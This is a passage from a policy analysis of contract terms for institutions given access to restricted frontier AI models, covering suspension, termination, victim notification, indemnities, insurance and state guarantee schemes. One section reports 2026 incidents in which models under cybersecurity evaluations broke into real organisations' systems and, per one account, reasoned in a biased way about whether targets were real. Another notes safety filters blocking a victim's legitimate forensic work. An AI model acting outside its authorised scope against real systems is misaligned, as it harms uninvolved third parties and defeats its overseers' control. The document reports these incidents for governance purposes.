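Anthropic's published terms let it suspend "any portion or all" of the service if it reasonably believes that a customer is violating the usage policy or that somebody is attacking the service. Anthropic does not have to prove a breach or start with the smallest possible suspension, and the suspension has no maximum length. As with a government-ordered suspension, Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. A customer that disagrees must try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days before beginning arbitration, but can ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime.

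A developer has good reason to want a clause that lets it suspend access before proving misuse, without liability for mistaken suspensions. It may know only that someone is using a hospital's API key to send attack code to a bank. If it had to prove misuse first, the attack would be over before it could act, and it would hesitate to suspend access at all if it had to pay for every mistake.

If someone steals the hospital's key and the developer notices strange requests, it could cut off the whole hospital just when the security team needs the model to help find the intruder. A grid operator could lose access for weeks because one engineer scanned the wrong address. These institutions cannot reasonably demand a veto over suspensions, but they should not accept a total suspension of unlimited length on suspicion alone.

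How much evidence the developer should need depends on how much it wants to cut off. Suppose a stolen key would cause a €10 million loss unless somebody blocks it. Blocking that key costs the hospital €1,000 in lost work, so it is worth doing if the chance that the suspicion is correct exceeds 1 in 10,000. Suspending the whole hospital during an intrusion might cost €500,000. If blocking the key has already removed nine tenths of the danger, the wider suspension can prevent at most €1 million of loss, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. Nobody will have these figures at three in the morning, but a clause can reflect the principle:

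> If the Developer has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse or compromise, it may immediately suspend the accounts and keys involved. It may suspend the Institution's whole access only if a narrower suspension would not prevent serious harm and the senior officer named in Annex D approves. The Developer will tell the Institution's duty officer within one hour and give written reasons within 24 hours. It will keep the fallback model available unless the same danger affects that model. A suspension ends after ten working days unless the Developer has shown a breach, the Institution has refused to cooperate, or the neutral reviewer extends the suspension. The Developer is not liable for a suspension that complies with this clause. If it suspends without reasonable grounds or restores access late, it will pay the Institution's direct losses up to the limit in Annex E.

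The developer can still take the first, narrow step on little proof, and the hospital gives up any claim for an honest mistake. Developers will probably resist the last sentence most. A hospital that has to choose should give up the compensation rather than the time limit, since money paid a year later does not help it during an intrusion. A grid operator should also use the model only in processes its staff can run without it, whatever the contract says.

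### Investigation, cure and termination

The institution should normally investigate first, because it knows its staff and systems. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use its services. An agency with secrets to protect will find many such requests unreasonable. If an institution's managers approved the misuse, they would be investigating themselves. In either case, the neutral reviewer whom the parties chose in advance should take over.

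Under Anthropic's terms, either party can end the agreement for a material breach by giving 30 days' notice, unless the other corrects the breach in that time. This works for an institution that has fallen behind on replacing its keys. It makes little sense for an attack on a bank, which nobody can undo. But if the developer could terminate immediately for any breach, an institution would be foolish to report one. The clause should therefore treat an institution that reports a dishonest employee differently from one that protects the employee:

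> The Institution has 30 days to correct a breach. The Developer may terminate immediately if the Institution's management approved an attack on a system outside Annex A, knowingly gave access to an unauthorised person, or obstructed an investigation. Misuse by a member of staff is not a ground for termination if the Institution reported it on time and removed that person's access.

These limits offer little protection if the developer can terminate without giving a reason. Anthropic's right to terminate for convenience would let it drop an institution that had corrected every breach. An institution should ask for six months' notice instead of 30 days, or ask that Anthropic not be allowed to terminate for convenience while the institution is repairing flaws that the model has found.

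The agreement should also specify which duties continue after it ends. Anthropic's terms list the clauses that survive but omit the restrictions on use, although a general provision preserves anything that must survive to fulfil its purpose. An agency that has lost access may still hold working attack code, so the agreement should expressly continue the limits on sharing that code, as well as the duties to keep logs and help with investigations. The agency could delete the code once the reviewer has a copy.

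### Telling the victims

People can't protect themselves or claim compensation if they don't know that somebody has attacked them. The developer may know before they do, but the duty of confidentiality that keeps it from reporting flaws to software makers can also stop it from telling victims. Anthropic's terms make an exception only for disclosures that the law requires. The agreement needs a wider one:

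> The Institution will notify each affected organisation within 72 hours of identifying it, giving the times, the systems affected and a technical contact. If the Institution does not, the Developer may notify the organisation despite any duty of confidentiality. Either party may delay a notice for as long as the police request the delay in writing.

An intelligence agency will not want to sign such a notice. It could send the warning through the national cyber response team, which would let the victim repair the damage but would not reveal whom to sue. If the ministry insists on anonymity, it should at least agree to consider claims through the same channel.

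Victims may also need access to the model. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from its intrusion, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted-access programme. A developer could promise the same access within a day to any victim of its customers.

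### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was the host provider in the best-documented case of a company cutting off an allied military unit. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use.

Less than three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said it found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on clouds run by other companies. After the Guardian's article, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource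 Centre.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

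On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* reports that the suspension covered Unit 8200 but not the army or the ministry as a whole. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, other cloud services and translation tools, and to help protect Israeli government networks. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been permissible.

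The suspension came too late to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to another extract from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft's caution was fair to its customer, but it gave the unit seven weeks to move its data. A developer of a restricted model is in a stronger position, because an agency can keep the answers it has received but can't take the hosted model with it.

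The case also shows that a host can find grounds for a partial suspension without reading any content. Invoices, storage volumes and server locations were enough once somebody knew what to look for. An access agreement with zero data retention should therefore let the developer use its billing and traffic records as evidence.

Microsoft has since created a channel for any employee to report a suspected breach of its policies, anonymously if they wish. This is sensible, because outsiders had to supply the first evidence in this case, and salespeople who depend on a ministry's business are badly placed to police it.

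### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, a company founded in Israel, sells spyware called Graphite to governments. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp disclosed that somebody had used Graphite to target about 90 people, including journalists and activists. The targets in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who belong to a group that rescues migrants at sea. Paragon's contracts with the Italian intelligence agencies prohibited use against journalists and human rights activists.

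Paragon and the Italian government disagree about how those contracts ended. The Guardian reported in early February that Paragon had suspended its Italian service when the first allegations appeared and terminated the contracts within a week because it concluded that Italy had broken its terms. A minister told parliament a few days later that the contracts were still in force. On 14 February the agencies and Paragon agreed to suspend use of the spyware.

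In June, Paragon stated publicly that it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts when they declined. The government's intelligence department replied that the check would have been too intrusive and would have damaged the agencies' reputation with foreign partners. The Italian side said the two had ended the contracts together.

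That month COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, reported that it had inspected the agencies' systems and found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato. It found that they had monitored Casarini and Caccia, with legal authorisation, because of a possible connection with irregular migration and not as human rights activists. A week later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported forensic evidence of Graphite on the phone of a second Fanpage journalist. The committee's report therefore did not settle who had targeted the site's staff.

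The finding about Casarini and Caccia exposes a weakness in the contract. Because the contract protected a category of people, the agencies could avoid the prohibition by classifying the same people differently. Paragon and Italy could both believe they had respected the contract's wording. A prohibition on particular acts, such as entering the phone of anyone who is not a suspect in a named criminal case, would have been harder to reinterpret.

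Paragon also had no way to prove its suspicion. According to the committee, Graphite recorded each use in a log that the agencies could not delete, but the log was on the agencies' own server, where Paragon could not read it. Paragon could only ask for access and then leave. Developers that install models on government networks will have the same problem unless the agency has already agreed to an inspection. The contract could name a domestic committee like COPASIR as the neutral reviewer, since COPASIR's members were already entitled to see intelligence secrets. Because COPASIR is part of the Italian state, Paragon might reasonably have wanted a technical expert of its own choosing to assist the committee.

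### When the tests attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations while taking security tests with reduced safeguards. Nobody intended the break-ins. In contractual terms they were mainly malfunctions, though carelessness in setting up the tests contributed.

Hugging Face detected the first intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, and the company reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype.

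The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The company then acted in this order:

- On Thursday 23 July it began the review, found the first suspicious records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.
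- On 24 July it identified all three incidents.
- On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests.
- On 30 July it published its account.

Anthropic stopped the tests before it knew exactly what had happened, which is what a suspension clause should encourage. It notified the victims three days after identifying the incidents, with a weekend in between. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without the review.

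The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of another model. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident was in a group of transcripts that Anthropic had not known involved internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity. It published these results on 9 September.

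So the January victim could not have heard from Anthropic for at least six months. A notice clause should require each party to keep updating its first report and to say which records it has not searched. The search also depended on records about seven months old, which is another reason to keep logs for 24 months.

### How Anthropic and Irregular divided the responsibility

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that neither company had known this and that either could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections or watching the logs more carefully. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and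 security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Irregular attributed one incident to "human oversight". Its engineers had invented a company name for the exercise and missed that it matched a real domain. Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally made internet access available, and it disabled the evaluation. But it pointed out that the models had no instructions to attack the real site, and that the site lacked several common security measures. It did not think the incident revealed anything notable about any particular model's behaviour.

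Anthropic's later analysis contradicts that last point. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed.

This change could matter to a victim's claim. According to the July account, much of the fault lay in a test environment that Irregular ran. According to the September account, more of it lay in the model, which only Anthropic could correct. Neither company has said publicly who would pay the affected organisations, and offering to treat the repairs as one's own responsibility does not amount to promising to pay for them. Before testing begins, a developer and its evaluator should write down who isolates the environment, who checks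 the isolation before each run and who watches the logs. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup more clearly.

According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI, another of its customers, on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during the same kind of test. This was two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. A contractor that serves several developers should have to warn all of them when it finds a fault they share. Its confidentiality agreement with one customer must not prevent that.

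### A trusted tester's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem the same week. Its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but a volunteer software maintainer had to catch the most serious attempt. AISI notified the platform involved and other affected parties before publishing.

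AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the discovery. This can easily happen when staff are busy containing an incident and working out what happened. Under a 24-hour notice clause, AISI would have been in breach despite its quick containment. The delay may also have done harm, because OpenAI could not warn its other testers until it knew. A one-paragraph notice on 28 July would have been enough.

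In response to the incidents, Anthropic paused all outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The prompt must state what the model may attack, and a monitor must end any run that goes outside those limits. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5, so allied institutions should expect new conditions too.

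The pause was a collective suspension that stopped testers that had done nothing wrong along with those that had. That may have been justified for a few weeks while nobody knew how far the problem extended. An institution that depends on the model should still ask for a clause that restores access early to anyone who can show the fault does not affect them.

### What cutting off an ally costs

Unit 8200 could move to another cloud, and Italy has spyware companies of its own. In both cases the supplier stopped its own participation without clearly stopping the conduct it objected to. Suspension should have more effect when the product is a restricted frontier model, since very few developers offer one. But an agency with access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can lose one and continue with the other. Each developer could reduce this problem by asking applicants whether another developer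 has suspended them for misuse, and a false answer would itself be a breach.

Some customers try to prevent suspension altogether. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that people in the industry believe Amazon's and Google's cloud agreements with Israel make it hard for those companies to cancel unilaterally. If that is right, Unit 8200 was moving towards a supplier with less power to enforce its terms. A host with such an agreement might be unable to carry out a developer's instruction to cut off a ministry, so the developer should ask whether the host could do so before offering a restricted model through it.

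Microsoft suffered commercially. By May 2026 the head of its Israeli business and several managers responsible for governance were leaving after an internal investigation. Globes reports that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that both sides expected to renew the ministry's contract on a smaller scale. Still, Microsoft kept most of the relationship while enforcing its terms against one unit. It probably could not have done both if it had been forced to serve either the whole ministry or none of it.

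If a developer terminated a national cybersecurity agency's contract, much of the harm would fall on the hospitals and water companies the agency protects, which would lose help because of something an analyst did. The agency might also turn to an open-weight model, whose developer imposes no monitoring and cannot withdraw it. These are strong reasons to suspend accounts readily but terminate contracts rarely. They are weaker when the agency's leadership ordered the misuse, because a developer that overlooks such an order has in effect given up its conditions, and other customers will notice.

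Even then, the developer can cut off the agency and still protect the people who depend on it. Before a termination takes effect, the agreement could give the responsible ministry ten working days to nominate another institution, such as the health service's own security team. The developer would quickly vet that institution and transfer the unfinished repairs to it, while the agency's access remained suspended.

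## Who pays: indemnities, caps, insurance and state guarantees

Once one party has paid a victim, the access agreement determines how much that party can recover from the others. In practice, the developers' published terms leave most of the risk with the customer, even though many clauses apply to both sides.

### Anthropic's cap and indemnities

Anthropic's commercial terms cap each party's liability at a year's fees. They also exclude consequential loss, meaning loss that follows only indirectly from a breach, and list lost profits, lost data and the cost of a substitute service as examples. If a hospital paid €300,000 a year and a fault in the model destroyed its patient files, the hospital could recover at most €300,000, and Anthropic would argue that it owed nothing for the files themselves because they are lost data.

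The liability cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic promises to cover only claims that the customer's paid use violated someone's intellectual property. The customer promises to cover claims related to its inputs, and claims over use that breaks the usage policy, the Service Specific Terms or the bans on reselling and copying the service. An institution therefore has unlimited liability for the kind of claim it is most likely to cause, while Anthropic's liability to the institution for a dangerous fault in the model is capped at a year's fees.

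Misuse clearly falls under the customer's indemnity. If an analyst uses the agency's account to attack a foreign company and the company wins damages from Anthropic, the agency has to reimburse Anthropic for the full amount.

It is less clear whether the indemnity applies when someone steals access to the customer's account, because it covers use by the customer or its users, and a thief is neither. Anthropic could reply that its terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. But if a thief's use does not count as the customer's, Anthropic has only an ordinary claim for breach of contract, which is capped. The hospital could owe €10 million under the indemnity but only €300,000 under the cap, so its lawyers should settle the point before signing.

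The hospital does not breach the usage policy if the model malfunctions during permitted work, but Anthropic could still argue that the victim's claim is "related to" the hospital's inputs because the model was acting on the hospital's prompt. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. These exceptions do not cover ordinary negligence, and a faulty model is unlikely to be a breach when Anthropic supplies it "as is". The hospital should ask to limit the inputs wording to claims that the hospital had no right to use the data it submitted.

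If the victim sues the hospital instead, the hospital may want Anthropic to pay a share, which English law allows when both are liable for the same damage. The cap would probably limit that share too, since Anthropic's terms apply it to negligence and strict product liability.

The party that gives an indemnity also controls the defence. A hospital that indemnifies Anthropic might therefore have to choose the lawyers and strategy for a case about how Anthropic's model works, and it would be entitled only to Anthropic's reasonable cooperation. Anthropic can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing. Both sides would be better off agreeing that the developer will run any case about the model's design.

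Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found that Anthropic required business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had not broken the terms. Anthropic has since narrowed this indemnity, so drafters should work from the current text.

These clauses do not bind a victim who did not sign the contract. They affect an injured patient only if they leave the defendant unable to pay.

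### OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI's standard business agreement has a similar cap, based on what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. The cap does not apply to indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The public copy of the full agreement dates from May 2025, but *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the same exceptions for the January 2026 version.

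OpenAI's terms allow more claims for indirect loss than Anthropic's do. A customer can claim for such loss if OpenAI neglects its promised security measures or breaches confidentiality, but the cap still applies. If OpenAI leaked an agency's prompts and the agency had to spend €4 million rebuilding its network, the agency could claim that cost but would recover no more than a year's payments unless it proved gross negligence or worse.

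OpenAI's customers also indemnify it for claims related to their content and to any application they build on the model. The agreement puts both the customer's input and the model's output under the heading of customer content, so OpenAI could argue that a destructive command written by the model is the customer's content, even if the customer was using the model as agreed. An institution should ask for the indemnity to expressly exclude claims caused by model malfunctions.

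AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires the broadest indemnity from customers. They must indemnify it for third-party claims concerning any use of its services, including any activity under their account, even if they broke no rule. They are responsible for an intruder's activity in the account too, except to the extent that AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. AWS can also charge hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering a court's demand for documents about such a claim.

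| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on ordinary claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments for the service concerned |
| Customer's indemnity | Its inputs, and use that breaks the rules | Its content and applications, and use that breaks the agreement | Any use of its account |
| A thief with the customer's key | Unclear | Probably covered, under the Trusted Access terms | Covered, unless AWS's breach caused it |
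| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |

An institution that uses a developer's model through AWS may owe two indemnities for the same event. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that the seller's licence terms may apply on top of AWS's. AWS's indemnity also protects its licensors, who could include the developer. If so, a developer whose own terms do not cover a stolen key might be able to rely on AWS's indemnity. The access agreement should state that it replaces both indemnities, and AWS would have to sign that part.

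Governments have already negotiated better terms. The US federal version of OpenAI's agreement, approved in April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and it removes the liability cap for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. An allied ministry can't rely on the American budget law behind the first change, but it can point out that OpenAI accepted the second.

### Preview models

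Under its Service Specific Terms, Anthropic gives no indemnity for services in pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form, and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less. This cap could be zero for an institution using only free credits. The customer's own indemnity to Anthropic remains unlimited.

OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, define these to include anything offered on a preview or early-access basis. The terms also exclude beta services from OpenAI's indemnities.

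Restricted models are often supplied as previews. Mythos Preview is labelled as one, and government testers work mostly with unreleased models. A trusted-access programme may have separate, better terms, but an institution should not assume so. It should ask the developer to state in writing whether the model counts as a preview. A tester that works unpaid, largely for the developer's benefit, has a particularly good reason to refuse an unlimited indemnity.

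### What to negotiate instead

A liability cap based on fees has little to do with the possible harm. If one agency pays €2 million a year for access to a model and another gets the same access through free credits, a key stolen from either could do the same damage. Large technology contracts therefore often set a separate, higher cap for security failures, stated as a fixed sum.

They can also give each other matching indemnities, so that each answers for what it controls. A contract filed by CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, shows that a host will sometimes accept this. CoreWeave promised to cover third-party claims against its customer over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer or its users caused it. AWS's standard terms do almost the opposite. A clause for a restricted model might read:

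> The Institution will indemnify the Developer against third-party claims to the extent that they result from misuse by the Institution's staff or contractors, or from its failure to take the security measures in Annex F. The Developer will indemnify the Institution against third-party claims to the extent that they result from a malfunction during permitted use, or from a security failure by the Developer or its contractors. Neither party will pay more than €25 million a year under this clause, unless its senior management approved the wrongdoing.

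If a thief gets in even though the institution took every measure in Annex F and the developer's security was sound, neither indemnity applies, and whoever has to pay the victim bears the loss. The parties could instead split such losses equally, which would give both a reason to keep improving the annex.

The developer will object that its promise carries more risk than the institution's. A careless contractor at one hospital will usually cause one incident, but a fault in the model could affect every customer in the same week. With 200 customers and a limit of €25 million each, the developer could owe up to €5 billion. It may therefore ask for a total limit across all its customers. That is understandable, but an institution then can't know how much protection it has, because other customers' claims may use up the money first. The institution should at least ask how the developer would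 divide the money and whether any of it is reserved for physical injury.

A limited indemnity from a hospital, backed by insurance, is worth more to the developer than an unlimited one. The hospital can't pay €50 million without closing wards, and the developer would damage its reputation by trying to collect it.

### What insurers cover

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI. An ordinary policy might therefore cover a loss involving AI because nothing excluded it, which insurers call silent cover. This is changing, at least in the United States. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes general liability cover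 for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and directors' liability policies. It covers almost any use or development of AI, and even a policyholder's failure to recognise AI content made by others. A testing firm whose policy contains that exclusion might have no professional liability cover for work done with a restricted model.

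It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expected some version in most types of policy, though some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording was still silent on AI in September, which could lead to disputes over claims.

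Cyber insurance is the most useful policy for an institution with access to a restricted model. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption caused by AI. But many cyber policies mainly protect the insured organisation's own network and data, and a hospital also needs cover for an attack launched on a bank through its account. Policies sold through Lloyd's of London usually exclude some attacks backed by foreign states, and state-backed attackers are among the most likely to want a cybersecurity agency's access.

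Insurers have little experience with which to price this risk. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Most of the litigation so far has been about matters such as intellectual property, privacy and what companies told their shareholders, and very little of it helps predict the cost of a stolen key. The law firm Fenwick compares the situation with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded cyber risk from general policies and later sold separate policies for it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes government measures to build a proper market sooner.

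In the meantime, an agreement that merely requires "adequate insurance" is nearly useless. It should name the risks:

> Each party will carry at least €25 million of liability and cyber insurance during this agreement and for three years afterwards. The insurance must expressly cover third-party claims arising from AI systems and from unauthorised use of the party's access. Every year, each party will send the other an insurance certificate and a copy of any AI exclusion.

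The three years matter because cyber and professional policies usually pay only if they are in force when the claim is made, which may be long after the attack. Many government agencies have no insurance because the state pays their claims from its budget. They can instead provide a letter from the finance ministry stating how much it will pay.

### The Price-Anderson Act

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, and its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them and no insurer would cover the whole risk.

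Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a reactor must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, whoever was at fault. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. In return, the Act limits the total the industry has to pay. The money comes in layers:

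1. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the agency that licenses reactors, puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country contributes equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, that makes about $15 billion.
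3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those contributions raises the total to about $16.3 billion, where the industry's liability ends.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that.

After an accident with $2 billion of damage, for example, the plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners across the industry would share the rest, paying about $15.8 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so compensation for a very large accident could take several years to arrive.

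The pool has never paid out. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. They had coverage available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left. A negligence suit would have taken far longer. But the limit could prove far too low. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

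A version for frontier models would first need a licence that developers could lose, since the Act works by making insurance a condition of running a reactor. It would also need more members or much larger contributions, because if only five developers joined, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear pool. Finally, it would have to define which accidents it covers. Instruments can detect a radioactive release, but investigators may never establish whether an intruder used a restricted model, a public one or none.

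Compensating victims in an allied country would also require a treaty. The nuclear industry has had one in force since 2015, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Each member country sets up its own compensation system, and all members contribute to an extra fund for damage that the national system does not cover. The fund would add only up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States, and American suppliers still do not know how their government will divide its contribution among them. An AI treaty could take the same form, with each ally covering the institutions it nominates.

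### Public Law 85-804

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets US defence-related agencies make contracts that ordinary procurement law would forbid, when doing so would help national defence. A department can use it to agree to indemnify a contractor for risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. A very senior official, normally the secretary of the department, must approve the indemnity. The Army used the law in 1998 to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine.

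The standard clause sets no maximum on what the government pays, making it one of the few exceptions to the rule against open-ended promises by American agencies. The government pays only what insurance does not, and it pays nothing if the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. For third-party claims, the clause covers death, injury, and damage to property or loss of its use, so it probably would not cover a bank's purely financial loss.

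The law protects contractors of the US government, so a direct agreement between Anthropic and a Polish ministry could not qualify. A US agency would have to buy the access and pass it on to the ministry, as the Pentagon does with weapons. The agency would also have to conclude that protecting a Polish network helps American defence, describe the hazardous risk precisely and add financial loss to the clause. This is plausible because the law can cover work that takes place abroad and mainly benefits foreigners. In 2014 President Obama authorised the American aid agency USAID to use it for contractors fighting Ebola in Africa.

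### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because companies feared lawsuits if their security products failed to stop a terrorist. A company submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which can approve it at two levels, designation and certification. Designation limits the seller's liability after an act of terrorism to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. It also protects customers, because victims can sue only the seller over the product. Certification adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence. Victims can rebut that presumption only by proving that the seller deceived the department in its application.

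The Act creates no fund, so victims bear any losses the insurance does not cover. Cybersecurity products can qualify for certification, and the security company FireEye had two certified in 2015. A restricted model used for defence might also qualify, but developers update their models every few months, and a significant change can call a model's certification into question.

The definition of terrorism is a bigger obstacle. The Secretary of Homeland Security must find that an unlawful act caused harm in the United States, using methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss to US citizens or institutions. A gang's theft from a German bank does not meet that test. Even after an attack in the United States, it may be unclear for years whether the Act applies. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM claimed the Act's protection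 because its security contractor had approval. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that claim.

To cover an ally's use of a frontier model, Congress would have to include harm abroad and ordinary crime in the law. The law still would not bind a German court hearing the bank's claim, so Germany would need a similar one. But Germany would have little reason to limit what its own citizens can recover from an American company.

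| Scheme | Who pays | Limit | What an ally's use would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | About $16.3 billion | Licensing, a larger pool and a treaty |
| Public Law 85-804 | US government | None in the standard clause | A contract with a US agency |
| SAFETY Act | The seller and its insurer | Insurance set by the department | A wider definition of terrorism, and matching laws abroad |

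### Do guarantees make people careless?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the risk they create. A related danger is moral hazard, where people take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes.

In the earlier example of an institution's stolen credentials, better security cost €20,000 a year and cut the chance of a €10 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. An institution that bears the whole loss saves an expected €150,000 a year by improving its security. If a guarantee limits its share of the loss to €1 million, it saves only €15,000 and has no financial reason to spend the €20,000. The same is true for any share below about €1.33 million.

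Defenders of the nuclear scheme reply that it keeps some pressure on owners to operate safely. Because they all pay for a large accident at any one plant, each has a reason to watch the others. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the industry founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. Insurers also look beyond the minimum legal requirements. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that a nuclear operator with well-documented safety management could reduce its exposure to liability and get insurance more easily. The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, but it can still fine them for safety violations, and the contractors' staff can face criminal charges.

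A state guarantee does little to make a company less careful if it covers only losses the company couldn't pay itself. A water company that has only €5 million is no more careful to avoid a €500 million claim than a €5 million one, because either would ruin it. A guarantee that starts at €5 million therefore hardly affects its behaviour, but the victims get paid. This argument is much weaker for the largest developers. A company that can settle a lawsuit for $1.5 billion has a great deal to lose, and a guarantee that started at €25 million would remove much of its reason to be careful.

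The moral-hazard objection is therefore a good reason not to shelter developers, but a weak reason to leave an ally's hospitals and water companies without support. Their own government is the natural guarantor, since it wants them to have the model and can inspect them. It could write:

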